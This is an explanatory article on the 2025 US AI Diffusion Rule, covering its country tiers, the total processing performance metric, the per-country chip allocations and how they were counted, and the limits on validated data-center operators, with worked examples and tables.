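# Country Compute Caps and Validated End-User Limits in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

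## What the rule controlled and how it measured computing power

In January 2025 the US government set numerical limits on the AI computing power that most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the limits in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule gave every country in a large middle group the same allocation of advanced AI chips for 2025 to 2027, and it set separate limits for data-center operators that passed a security review.

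BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on January 13, 2025, one week before President Biden left office, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, and data centers had until January 15, 2026 to meet some security requirements. BIS never enforced the rule. On May 13, it began to rescind the regulation and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

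### The vocabulary of export licensing

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. BIS maintains the Export Administration Regulations, which sort sensitive goods into numbered classes and list the destinations that require a license for each class. Advanced AI chips fall in class 3A090, and computers that contain them in class 4A090. The regulations cover shipments of controlled items out of the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports), and transfers to a new holder within the same foreign country (in-country transfers).

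US export controls can apply to chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has them made in Taiwan. Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to US controls if certain American technology or software went into the chip or the plant that produced it. The Diffusion Rule extended this to advanced AI chips going to any destination in the world. Without that extension, a limit on exports from the United States would have missed most of the supply.

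A license exception lets exporters ship without applying for a license if they and the buyer meet stated conditions. These conditions often include paperwork, such as a signed certificate from the buyer, so BIS can still get some information about the trade.

If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State under a standard set by the regulations. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers grant the license unless they have a reason to refuse, while a presumption of denial requires the applicant to persuade them to approve it. A policy of denial is stricter. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, takes it to mean that BIS will refuse the application. The Diffusion Rule was unusual in tying the review standard to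 a running total. Applications had a presumption of approval until a country used up its allocation, after which a policy of denial applied.

### From controls on China to a worldwide license

BIS had been building toward the rule for just over two years. In October 2022 it began to require licenses for sending advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It argued that the Chinese military would use AI to speed up its decisions and to model weapons, and that the state would use it for mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the chip controls to more countries of concern, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. It also changed the technical test that determined which chips needed a license. In October 2024 it opened its validated end-user (VEU) program to data centers. A VEU is a company that BIS has examined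 and approved in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a license for each shipment.

All of these controls covered a short list of worrying destinations, where BIS judged that even a small number of chips could do harm. The Diffusion Rule addressed large quantities and all other destinations. It required a license for advanced AI chips going anywhere, with exceptions and approval routes for trade that BIS considered safe.

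The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its output. BIS imposed a worldwide license requirement on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, a scale just beyond the largest models of the day. The requirement did not apply to models whose developers had published the weights. It set no quotas and worked separately from the chip allocations, but the two controls shared a rationale because training a model of that scale required thousands of advanced chips.

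### What BIS wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its case for the rule with the risk of theft and diversion. It argued that sending advanced models, or the means to produce them, anywhere outside the United States raises the risk that a hostile government or terrorist group will obtain them, and that some risk remains even with a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. It cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was necessary. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS examine such deals.

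But BIS also gave two reasons for allowing chip exports. Companies and researchers abroad would find beneficial uses for AI that American firms would miss, and they needed hardware to do so. American AI developers might also need large data centers overseas to keep their lead. In a January 2025 fact sheet, the White House put the commercial hope more bluntly, saying that the world's AI should run "on American rails."

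BIS tried to serve both purposes by controlling where the largest concentrations of chips were located. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, thousands of chips working together on one job, and BIS wanted those clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. Smaller quantities of chips could spread more freely, and the rule placed no new restrictions on access to finished models over the internet. BIS also expected that if the largest clusters and most advanced model weights spread in stages, governments and developers would have time to learn the dangers of each generation of models and prepare for them.

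### Three groups of countries

Lawyers and commentators soon described the rule's geography as three tiers, though the regulation itself does not use the word.

Tier one consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, five in the Asia-Pacific region (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). BIS said it chose partners whose governments had measures in place against the diversion of advanced technology and whose industries were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The White House said the 18 faced "no restrictions," which was a slight overstatement because chips moved to tier one under a new license exception that had conditions. The buyer had to certify, among other things, that it would not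 resell the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent them out to such companies for training frontier models.

Tier three consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS kept its strict existing policy toward tier three, with a presumption of denial for the most advanced chips.

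Every other country was in tier two, the only tier with country allocations. Tier two included India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. It also included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, among them Poland and Portugal, so the rule split the EU's single market between two tiers.

BIS determined a buyer's tier by both its location and where the company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany faced the presumption of denial that applied to China, and an Indian firm's subsidiary in France could not use the tier-one exception. An American or Japanese company that built in Brazil had options that a Brazilian company lacked.

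### Total processing performance

A limit on computing power needs a unit, and a count of chips would have been a poor one, since one model of chip can do several times the work of another. BIS used total processing performance, or TPP. It had introduced the measure in October 2023 to replace an earlier one that it called "bits × TOPS," where TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. Companies had complained that nobody agreed on what an "operation" was. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency conceded the ambiguity and adopted a stricter definition, which the Diffusion Rule kept. For each processing unit on a chip,

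**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

and the chip's TPP is the sum over all its processing units.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist largely of this step, repeated many times. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Data sheets already follow this convention, so their published rates need to be multiplied only by the bit length, not doubled again.

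Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. Including bit length in TPP makes chips comparable across levels of precision, because hardware can typically perform about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. BIS gives the example of a chip that runs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and another that runs 300 trillion at 16 bits. Both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts.

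BIS also requires the dense figure, which is a chip's speed without skipping zeros in a table of numbers. This makes a large difference because many AI chips can skip some of those zeros, exploiting what engineers call sparsity, and manufacturers sometimes advertise the higher speed that results. *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), by the chip maker Qualcomm, warns that sparse methods tend to make a neural network less accurate and require extra effort in training.

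Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models when BIS was drafting the rule, has a TPP of about 15,800. This is its peak dense rate at 8 bits, about 1,979 trillion operations per second (teraflops), multiplied by 8. The result is the same at 16 bits because the rate halves and the bit length doubles. If BIS had accepted the sparse rate, which Nvidia puts at about twice the dense rate, each chip would have used up twice as much of every limit.

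The country allocation was 790 million TPP, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The White House fact sheet also gives 50,000, but it refers only to "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip the H100 is) and names no model. Its other conversions suggest that it used the H100 too. It equates the small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP with 1,700 chips, and the highest limit for a nationally approved operator, 5.064 billion TPP, with 320,000, both of which imply about 15,800 TPP per chip. Dividing any limit in the rule by 15,800 therefore gives a convenient measure of its size, usually called H100 equivalents.

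The same allocation covers fewer chips when the chips are more powerful. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak dense rate of about 4,500 teraflops at 8 bits, which makes its TPP about 36,000. A country's 790 million TPP would cover roughly 22,000 of them, and the small-order limit about 750. Setting the limits in TPP rather than in chips kept the amount of computing power they allowed constant, so BIS did not have to amend them each time Nvidia released a faster product.

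TPP also helped determine which chips fell under the worldwide license requirement. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more (the H100's is more than three times that), as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon, counting only silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 and 250 square millimeters of such silicon would have a density of 6.4 and fall under the worldwide requirement. With 400 square millimeters, its density would be 4, and only the older, narrower controls would apply.

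BIS added the density test in 2023 to close a loophole. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that without the test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a restricted one. For example, three chips of 1,600 TPP each add up to 4,800.

### What the measure leaves out

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic rate but not its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch data to work on, which also affects how useful it is for AI. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is about 40 percent faster, which helps a good deal when a model is answering users. BIS did address memory elsewhere. In December 2024 it placed separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. The Diffusion Rule also required exporters to report memory bandwidth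 alongside TPP for certain chips bound for tier three, but it did not adjust the allocations to account for bandwidth.

The measure also omits networking. The October 2022 test had included interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbors, but the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped it a year later. This is a real gap in a rule about large clusters. Fifty thousand H100s spread across forty small data centers have the same total TPP as fifty thousand in one building with a fast network, although the single site is far better suited to training a frontier model. The allocation still indirectly limited cluster size, since no cluster can be larger than a country's total stock of chips, but it counted a hospital's machines the same way as a training cluster's.

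TPP also does not account for how long chips run. It is a rate, whereas training a model takes a total amount of computation. Running continuously at their 16-bit peak, 50,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for a controlled model, in about 23 days. With 1,700 H100s, the same job would take nearly two years. Real training runs take longer because they achieve only a fraction of the peak. A country that had filled its allocation could therefore still have reached 10^26 operations, given enough time and a good network. The limit worked by making such a run slower and harder to organize.

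These omissions have a practical defense. Peak rate and bit length are on the manufacturer's data sheet, so an exporter can quickly calculate an order's TPP, and BIS can check the result without seeing the machine. A measure that tracked useful performance more closely would have depended on the network, the software and the task, so two honest companies could have reported different numbers for the same hardware.

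### Four routes into a tier-two country

The requirements for a tier-two buyer depended mainly on the size of the order. A university that wanted 500 H100s needed about 7.9 million TPP, well within the exception for small orders. A local cloud company that wanted 5,000 needed about 79 million. Its supplier had to apply for a license, and approval would have used a tenth of the country's three-year allocation. An operator with larger plans had reason to seek VEU status. Companies from either of the top two tiers could apply to become national VEUs, one country at a time, while those from tier one could also apply to become universal VEUs, with a single approval for data centers in many countries.

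| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Main formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception (License Exception Low Processing Performance) | Any buyer without a location or parent company in tier three | 26.9 million TPP per owner per calendar year (about 1,700 H100s) | Certificate from the buyer; direct shipment, with no distributor in between |
| License under the country allocation | Buyers without VEU status | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | License application with a purchase order |
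| Universal VEU | Operators with headquarters in tier one | 7 percent of the company's own computing power in any one tier-two country, and 25 percent across all of them | One approval, then notice to BIS 180 days before shipping to a new data center |
| National VEU | Operators with headquarters outside tier three | A quarterly limit per company and country, rising to 5.064 billion TPP in 2027 (about 320,000 H100s) | A separate approval for each country |

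The rule also allowed some chips to be exported in other ways. One exception covered chips moving through factories and warehouses, to avoid disrupting the supply chain. Another covered powerful chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming hardware. If a company headquartered in a tier-one country lacked VEU status, it could still apply for an ordinary license in a tier-two country, with a presumption of approval.

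## The cap on each country and how it was to be counted

BIS placed the country allocation in section 742.6(b)(10)(iii) of the Export Administration Regulations, among the standards for reviewing license applications. Officials were to switch from a presumption of approval to a policy of denial once a tier-two country's licenses for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if its government gave assurances that it would protect advanced chips in line with US security interests. A full increase would have brought the allocation to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks, but a company could prompt them. An applicant that wanted more than the allocation allowed was to say so in its application and name the foreign officials BIS should contact.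 BIS added a list of countries with higher caps to the regulations, but the list was empty when the rule was published. BIS began to rescind the rule four months later.

BIS did not explain what officials should do with an application that would push a country over its cap. Suppose a country had 50 million TPP left and a supplier applied to ship 79 million. The country had not yet met its allocation, so the policy of denial did not apply, but licensing the full order would have exceeded the cap. Officials could perhaps have licensed part of the order.

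### From a purchase order to a running total

If the local cloud company wanted 5,000 H100s, its supplier would first need a purchase order or an equivalent contract. The order could be contingent on the license, but it had to cover chips that the supplier would actually sell, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Without this requirement, a company could have applied for far more chips than it needed and tied up its country's allocation.

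The supplier then calculates the TPP by adding up the ratings of all the chips in each product. A server with eight H100s has about 126,400 TPP, and 625 of those servers have 79 million. The supplier enters the total in block 22(j) of the application in SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, and can attach its calculation in a letter of explanation. If it is also selling to two other tier-two countries, it has to file a separate application for each, so that BIS can count each amount against the right country's cap.

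If the reviewing departments approve, BIS adds the 79 million to the country's total. The supplier generally has one year to ship, though it can ask for longer. Most export licenses allow four years. The paragraphs on purchase orders and separate applications remained after the cap ended, and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still included them in August 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also promised to keep the public informed of the totals. Its web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, included a "Country Allocation Dashboard," a downloadable table of each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to date. The first version, dated January 15, 2025, gave January 1 as the start of the count. The February 10 update changed this to January 13, the day the rule took effect.

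The early totals would have had a large gap, because BIS started counting in January but did not require exporters to comply until May 15. Until then, suppliers could still ship chips to many tier-two countries without a license, and a total based on licenses could not include them. In parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, older controls already required a license for advanced chips, so shipments there could start using up the allocation immediately. Two countries that received the same number of chips in March 2025 could therefore have had different amounts of their allocations left in May.

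### An installed base measured in licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined each country's cap as the chips in place at a given time but measured it by the licenses granted over a period. In the regulation, it called the 790 million TPP a "permitted cumulative installed base," and in the next sentence it said it would track progress by totaling the TPP licensed to each destination from 2025 on.

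The two measures differ from the start because chips exported before 2025 do not count. A country with 30,000 H100s and a country with none would both have started at zero and could each have added 50,000. The first could therefore have reached 80,000 H100s with a counted "installed base" of 50,000.

BIS also wrote that it would total the TPP licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year," which introduced another discrepancy. This wording is in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the regulation's legal text. Taken alone, it would restart the count every January and allow 790 million TPP per country each year, or 2.37 billion over three years. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, because elsewhere in the preamble it wrote that the figure covered the entire period through 2027, and the regulation, which prevails over the preamble, has a cumulative count. *The AI Diffusion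 Framework* (Harithas 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also treats the cap as a single allocation for the three years. Perkins Coie describes the cap as the processing power that exporters may send to a country during a given period. This is a flow, which matches the counting method better than BIS's own label does.

The distinction would also have mattered at the end of 2027, because BIS set no allocation for later years, though it planned to review the matter annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. A limit on the installed base could have continued into 2028, and a country that had reached it would have remained at its limit, whereas a three-year quota would have expired and left officials with no number to apply. BIS wrote in the preamble that its licensing policies would continue unless it changed the regulations, but it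 did not say whether that included the 790 million cap.

Chips that break or leave the country raise a similar problem. Under a true limit on the installed base, replacing a failed chip would not use up more of the allocation. BIS accepted this in the preamble, where it wrote that chips subject to attrition "will no longer count toward the allocation" and listed loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale as examples. But the regulation itself includes a similar sentence only in its section on national VEUs, not in its section on country allocations. That sentence refers to "allocations" in general, so a lawyer could argue that it covers countries too, but its placement suggests otherwise.

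Even if BIS had granted the credit, it would have needed to learn which chips were gone. The rule required VEUs to report attrition in their twice-yearly accounts but imposed no such duty on ordinary licensees. BIS could have made reporting a condition of individual licenses, though the rule included no standard condition. Companies would also have had little reason to volunteer the information, because any room they freed up would have gone back to the country's common allocation, where a competitor could have claimed it.

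### Three years in an invented country

The following table shows how much the two measures could differ. It assumes that the rule was in full force from the start and that the country had no advanced chips before 2025. The "license total" follows the regulation, while "chips in place" treats the cap as a limit on chips actually installed and applies the attrition credit from the preamble. Both are in millions of TPP, at 15,800 TPP per H100.

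| Year | Event | License total | Chips in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A cloud company receives 15,000 H100s under a license | 237.0 | 237.0 |
| 2025 | A telephone company obtains a license for 10,000 H100s, then loses its financing; the license expires unused in 2026 | 395.0 | 237.0 |
| 2026 | A research institute receives 10,000 H100s under a license | 553.0 | 395.0 |
| 2026 | The cloud company scraps 1,000 failed chips | 553.0 | 379.2 |
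| 2027 | The cloud company sells 5,000 chips to a local bank, under a new license | 632.0 | 379.2 |
| End | Room left under the cap of 790 million | 158.0 | 410.8 |

Now a manufacturer applies for 15,000 H100s, or 237 million TPP. The order exceeds the remaining allocation by 79 million TPP if the count is based on licenses, but fits easily if it is based on chips in place. The balances under the two methods differ by 252.8 million TPP, equal to 16,000 H100s or almost a third of the allocation.

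Unused licenses account for most of the difference. BIS limited licenses to one year, which would have helped it identify abandoned orders, but the regulation has no step for subtracting an expired license from the total. BIS might have subtracted them anyway. But it could not have waited until the chips arrived to count a license, because it would have risked approving more than the cap allowed. A sound method would have been to reserve the quantity when BIS granted the license and release whatever the supplier had not shipped by the expiration date.

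The cloud company needed a license to resell the chips to the bank, because the worldwide license requirement covered transfers within a country and the exception for small orders did not. If BIS had added up all licenses literally, it would have counted the same 5,000 chips twice, although they never left the country. The attrition credit for resale would have fixed this by removing the chips from the seller's account when they entered the buyer's. If the cloud company had instead sold the chips to a buyer in a neighboring tier-two country, BIS would have counted them against the neighbor's cap. Without the credit, they would also have continued to count against the first country's cap.

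The calendar-year wording would have given a third balance, 711 million TPP left for 2027, because the only license that year was for the resale, at 79 million TPP.

If the cloud company had become a national VEU, it would have received its own allocation, separate from the country's, and would no longer have needed licenses, according to public guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The guidance did not make clear whether chips the company had already received under a license would still count against the country's cap. If BIS had moved them to the company's allocation, the country would have regained up to 237 million TPP.

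### Which country is charged

The regulation covers licenses for shipments to a tier-two country and licenses for shipments to companies headquartered in one. The destination and the headquarters are usually in the same country, but they differ when a company builds abroad.

Suppose an Indian company without validated end-user status wants 10,000 H100s for a data center in Brazil. Both countries have an allocation, and the regulation's wording on which applications an allocation covers fits either country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to count chips licensed to each "destination," and its public guidance confirmed that approved total processing performance (TPP) counts against the host country. The order would therefore have used 158 million TPP of Brazil's allocation and none of India's.

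This method follows the hardware, which suits a rule about where large clusters are. But the cap did not limit how much a tier-two company could acquire in total. A rich company could have sought licenses in ten other tier-two countries and drawn on their allocations without using any of its home country's. That would have left less for the host countries' own companies, and the rule gave the host governments no say in who used the allocations.

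An American company without VEU status could have crowded out local buyers even more effectively. Its applications had a presumption of approval, and the preamble applies the country allocation only to companies based outside tier one. Yet in the public guidance's example, BIS counts chips for a company without VEU status against the host country's allocation, with no exception for American companies. If both statements hold, a license for 50,000 H100s in Brazil could have used up Brazil's whole allocation. Brazilian companies would then have faced a policy of denial, while the American company's next order would still have had a presumption of approval. The regulation itself is less clear, since its paragraph on country allocations also covers any shipment to a tier-two destination. BIS did not say whether that paragraph or the one on the presumption of approval took priority.

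The same overlap affected an Indian company building in France. France was in tier one, so one paragraph gave the application a presumption of approval without a cap. India was in tier two, so the other paragraph subjected the company to a country allocation. But France had no allocation to count the exports against, and counting them against India's would have contradicted the host-country method. The most workable reading is that the company needed a license but faced no numerical limit in France.

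Before choosing among these policies, officials would have had to find out who owned the buyer. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely. Volvo's headquarters are in tier one, but because its parent is Chinese, a Volvo data center in Brazil would have faced the presumption of denial for tier three, no matter how much of Brazil's allocation remained.

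### One number for every country

BIS gave India the same allocation as Iceland. The 50,000 H100s amounted to one chip for about every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland. The 17 European Union members in tier two each had their own allocation, for a total of about 850,000 H100s, although India has roughly ten times their combined population.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called these "uniform default country allocations" and said they would limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to qualify for VEU status. It did not explain how it arrived at 790 million TPP, though it based the limits for national VEUs on an analysis of the clusters needed to train the largest models. An equal cap was simple to publish and spared BIS from ranking some 150 countries by size or trustworthiness. Under it, most of these countries would probably never have come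 near the limit, while a few would have reached it quickly.

Malaysia is the clearest example of the latter. Using data from SemiAnalysis, CSIS expected the country's data-center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to the most advanced Nvidia chips. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the entire allocation would have needed about 70 megawatts. The capacity planned for advanced chips could have supported more than 20 times as many chips as the allocation allowed.

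That comparison overstates the shortfall, because some of this space would not have depended on the country allocation. American operators could have filled part of it as universal VEUs, within their own limits. Chinese companies had leased other parts, and CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts by 2027. ByteDance could not have used the allocation to get its own chips, because its Chinese headquarters placed it in tier three. The cap would have most restricted Malaysian and other tier-two companies that wanted to own large numbers of chips without going through VEU approval.

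Some tier-two countries stood to gain, namely those in the Middle East and Central Asia to which exporters already needed a license to sell. Their buyers would have had a presumption of approval up to a known limit. CSIS describes this as access without a license, which is correct only for small orders, because purchases under the country allocation still required a license.

### A fixed cap and a moving frontier

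The allocation stayed at 790 million TPP for three years, though BIS expected the largest AI clusters to grow several times over in that period. The best-known estimate of the effect, by Harithas, is that the cap of 49,901 H100 equivalents would amount to only about 6,373 chips in 2027.

The 49,901 figure is 790 million divided by a more exact rating for the H100, about 15,831 TPP. For the rest of the calculation, Harithas rounded up to 50,000 H100s and used figures from SemiAnalysis to convert them into newer Nvidia chips. In the chart CSIS published with the study, they are equivalent to 21,988 B200s or 13,193 GB300s. The latter figure implies a rating of about 60,000 TPP for the GB300.

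Harithas had no product to use for the last step, so he relied on an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the performance of machine-learning hardware doubles every 1.9 years. Over two years, performance would grow by a factor of 2^(2/1.9), or about 2.07, and 13,193 divided by 2.07 is 6,373. The "2027 equivalent" is therefore a hypothetical chip with a TPP of about 124,000. Harithas marked the figure as his own estimate and cautioned that Nvidia's future chips might improve by more or less than the trend.

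He concluded from the shrinking chip counts that the cap would increasingly limit the computing power available to tier-two countries. The conversion does not establish this, because BIS set the cap in TPP, so the 6,373 chips of 2027 would have the same peak performance as 50,000 H100s. The estimate also assumes that the country saves its whole allocation for 2027, but it would probably have bought several generations of chips before then.

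Counting chips can also understate the cap. Harithas argued that the cap was substantial at first because it allowed more than double the computing power of the roughly 25,000 A100 chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. That ratio is right for the number of chips, but an A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, less than a third of the H100's, so the cap allowed more than six times the computing power of the GPT-4 cluster.

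A fixed cap quickly shrinks relative to the computing power that leading developers use. The Bureau of Industry and Security scheduled increases in the limits for national VEUs, keeping them about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. In the first quarter of 2025, a national VEU could have 633 million TPP in one country, and the country's own allocation was 25 percent larger. Under the schedule, the company's limit would rise to about twice the country's allocation by the end of 2025 and to more than six times that allocation in 2027.

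If the 12-month lag is taken literally, the schedule also gives the size of a frontier cluster. The early 2026 limit of 1.899 billion TPP would match what a leading developer needed in early 2025, and the early 2027 limit of 5.064 billion would match the need in early 2026. The country allocation would then have fallen from about 42 percent of a frontier cluster to about 16 percent in one year, assuming a country put all its licensed chips in one place. These figures are forecasts by BIS, which designed the rule around them.

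BIS wrote that the allocation would let tier-two buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier." That may have been roughly right for a country that concentrated its chips in early 2025, but it became less plausible with each new generation of models because the cap stayed fixed as the frontier advanced. The doubled cap for governments that gave assurances would not have helped for long. On the agency's schedule, the limit for a single national VEU exceeded the ordinary country allocation in the second quarter of 2025 and the doubled one in the fourth.

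## The limits on approved data-center operators

All licensed buyers in a tier-two country would have shared its country allocation, so a data-center operator with large plans there had good reason to seek VEU status instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security offered this status in two forms. A universal VEU could place a set share of its own computing power in tier-two countries. A national VEU could have a set quantity of TPP in one country, and that quantity rose each quarter.

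### Who could apply

Universal status, which covered many countries with a single approval, was open only to companies that had their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in tier one. BIS planned to decide on complete applications within 30 days and promised to add no conditions beyond its published guidelines. The company had to give BIS 180 days' notice for a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. Even after granting universal status, BIS could require a license for such a move or set extra conditions for entering a country.

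National status was also open to tier-two companies, and BIS could add conditions to it depending on the location. BIS asked applicants for national status, but not those for universal status, to list their current and potential customers.

Both types of VEU had to meet the same security standards. A VEU could not have ties to the foreign military and intelligence organizations that BIS restricts, and it had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from tier-three manufacturers. Every year an outside assessor had to certify that its data centers met requirements based on FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's security program for cloud services. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

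### Why the owner and the operator both needed approval

Several companies often share the work of one data center. One owns the building, another owns the chips, a third guards the site, and customers use the machines over the internet. BIS told the owner of the chips to apply for VEU status. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own VEU status. Other participants, such as the landlord, only had to give written assurances.

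BIS did not explain why it required a review of both the owner and the operator, but the reason is fairly clear. The owner can sell the chips or move them abroad, while the operator controls who can enter the building and log in. If BIS had examined only the owner, a company it knew nothing about could have been running the machines, and examining only the operator would have given it no control over the company whose chips counted toward the limits.

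The rule's preamble and regulation differ on which approval the operator needed. According to the preamble, the owner and the operator must each have "a VEU authorization." The regulation requires the operator of a universal VEU's chips to be a universal VEU itself, which no tier-two company could be. An American cloud company therefore could not have used its universal approval for chips that an Emirati company ran in Abu Dhabi, even if BIS had approved the Emirati company as a national VEU.

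### Shares of a company's own fleet

The limits on a universal VEU were percentages of its total AI computing power. BIS defined this as the combined TPP of all chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned in any country, counting only chips above the worldwide license threshold. The table applies the limits to a fleet of 1 million H100 equivalents.

| Limit | Where it applied | Maximum for this fleet |
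|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Any one country outside tier one | 70,000 |
| 25 percent | All countries outside tier one combined | 250,000 |
| 50 percent | All countries outside the United States (US companies only) | 500,000 |

The limits apply together. If the company reached the 7 percent limit in each of three tier-two countries, it would have 210,000 H100 equivalents there and could add only 40,000 in the rest of the tier. An American company that used its full 250,000 in tier two could put another 250,000 in partner countries such as Japan or Germany. It would have to keep the other 500,000 in the United States.

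A company at its limit could expand abroad only by expanding elsewhere too. Suppose the company already has 70,000 H100 equivalents in Brazil and wants 10,000 more. Its total fleet has to grow by

**10,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 142,857**

Only 10,000 of these can go to Brazil, so the company needs about 132,857 in other countries. That is more than any single data center held when BIS issued the rule, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites. If the company has also reached its 25 percent limit, at least 107,143 of the new total must be in tier one.

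An operator at the 7 percent limit in a country had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each chip it added there. At the 25 percent limit, it had to add three chips in tier one for each one in tier two, and at the 50 percent limit, one chip in the United States for each one abroad.

### Hard cases for the ratio

A company can exceed the 7 percent country limit without sending any more chips abroad. Suppose the same company, with 70,000 H100 equivalents in Brazil, scraps old chips equal to 100,000 H100s at home. Its total falls from 1 million to 900,000, which lowers its limit in Brazil to 63,000, 7,000 less than it has there. But the company may not "transfer or install" more than 7 percent of its computing power in one country, and scrapping chips at home is neither. On this reading, it has not broken the rule and could leave its existing chips in Brazil running, but it could not send more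 there until its total recovered.

Under an additional phrase in the 50 percent limit, however, BIS was to measure it on February 1 and August 1, the dates when VEUs filed their chip accounts. This looks more like a test of what a company has than of what it does. If an American company had half of its 1 million H100 equivalents abroad and scrapped 100,000 at home, 56 percent of the rest would be abroad. It would fail the test on the next date unless it installed 100,000 in the United States or brought 50,000 back. Between the two dates, it could apparently exceed 50 percent without consequence. The 7 and 25 percent limits have no measuring dates, so a company presumably had to check them before each shipment.

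A company's total also included chips it owned but had not installed, so 142,857 new H100s in an American warehouse would have made room for 10,000 in Brazil as soon as the company took ownership. A merger would also have raised the limits. If a company with 1 million H100 equivalents had bought one with 500,000, and all the chips were in the United States, its limit in each tier-two country would have risen by 35,000.

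Renting chips did not raise a company's limits. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a data center under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch projects that it will have about 5.1 million H100 equivalents in late 2028. Under the rule's 7 percent limit, a site of that size would have allowed Oracle to put about 357,000 H100 equivalents in each tier-two country, but it would have added nothing to OpenAI's limits. A developer that rented all its chips would have had a limit of zero in each of those countries, though it could still have rented chips there within the limits of the company that owned them.

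### The quarterly limits for national VEUs

BIS gave national VEUs fixed amounts, shown here with H100 equivalents rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Quarter | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
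| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064 | 320,000 |

All the TPP figures are multiples of 15,825, which is very close to the H100's rating. BIS seems to have chosen round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. The limit rises by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s a quarter at first and by 50,000 from the second quarter of 2026, then stays the same throughout 2027.

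Each figure caps the total number of chips a company could have in the country during that quarter, not the number it could add. A company with 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025 could install up to 20,000 more in the third. Unlike the country allocation, the limit has no exemption for chips from before 2025, so those chips would apparently have counted toward it.

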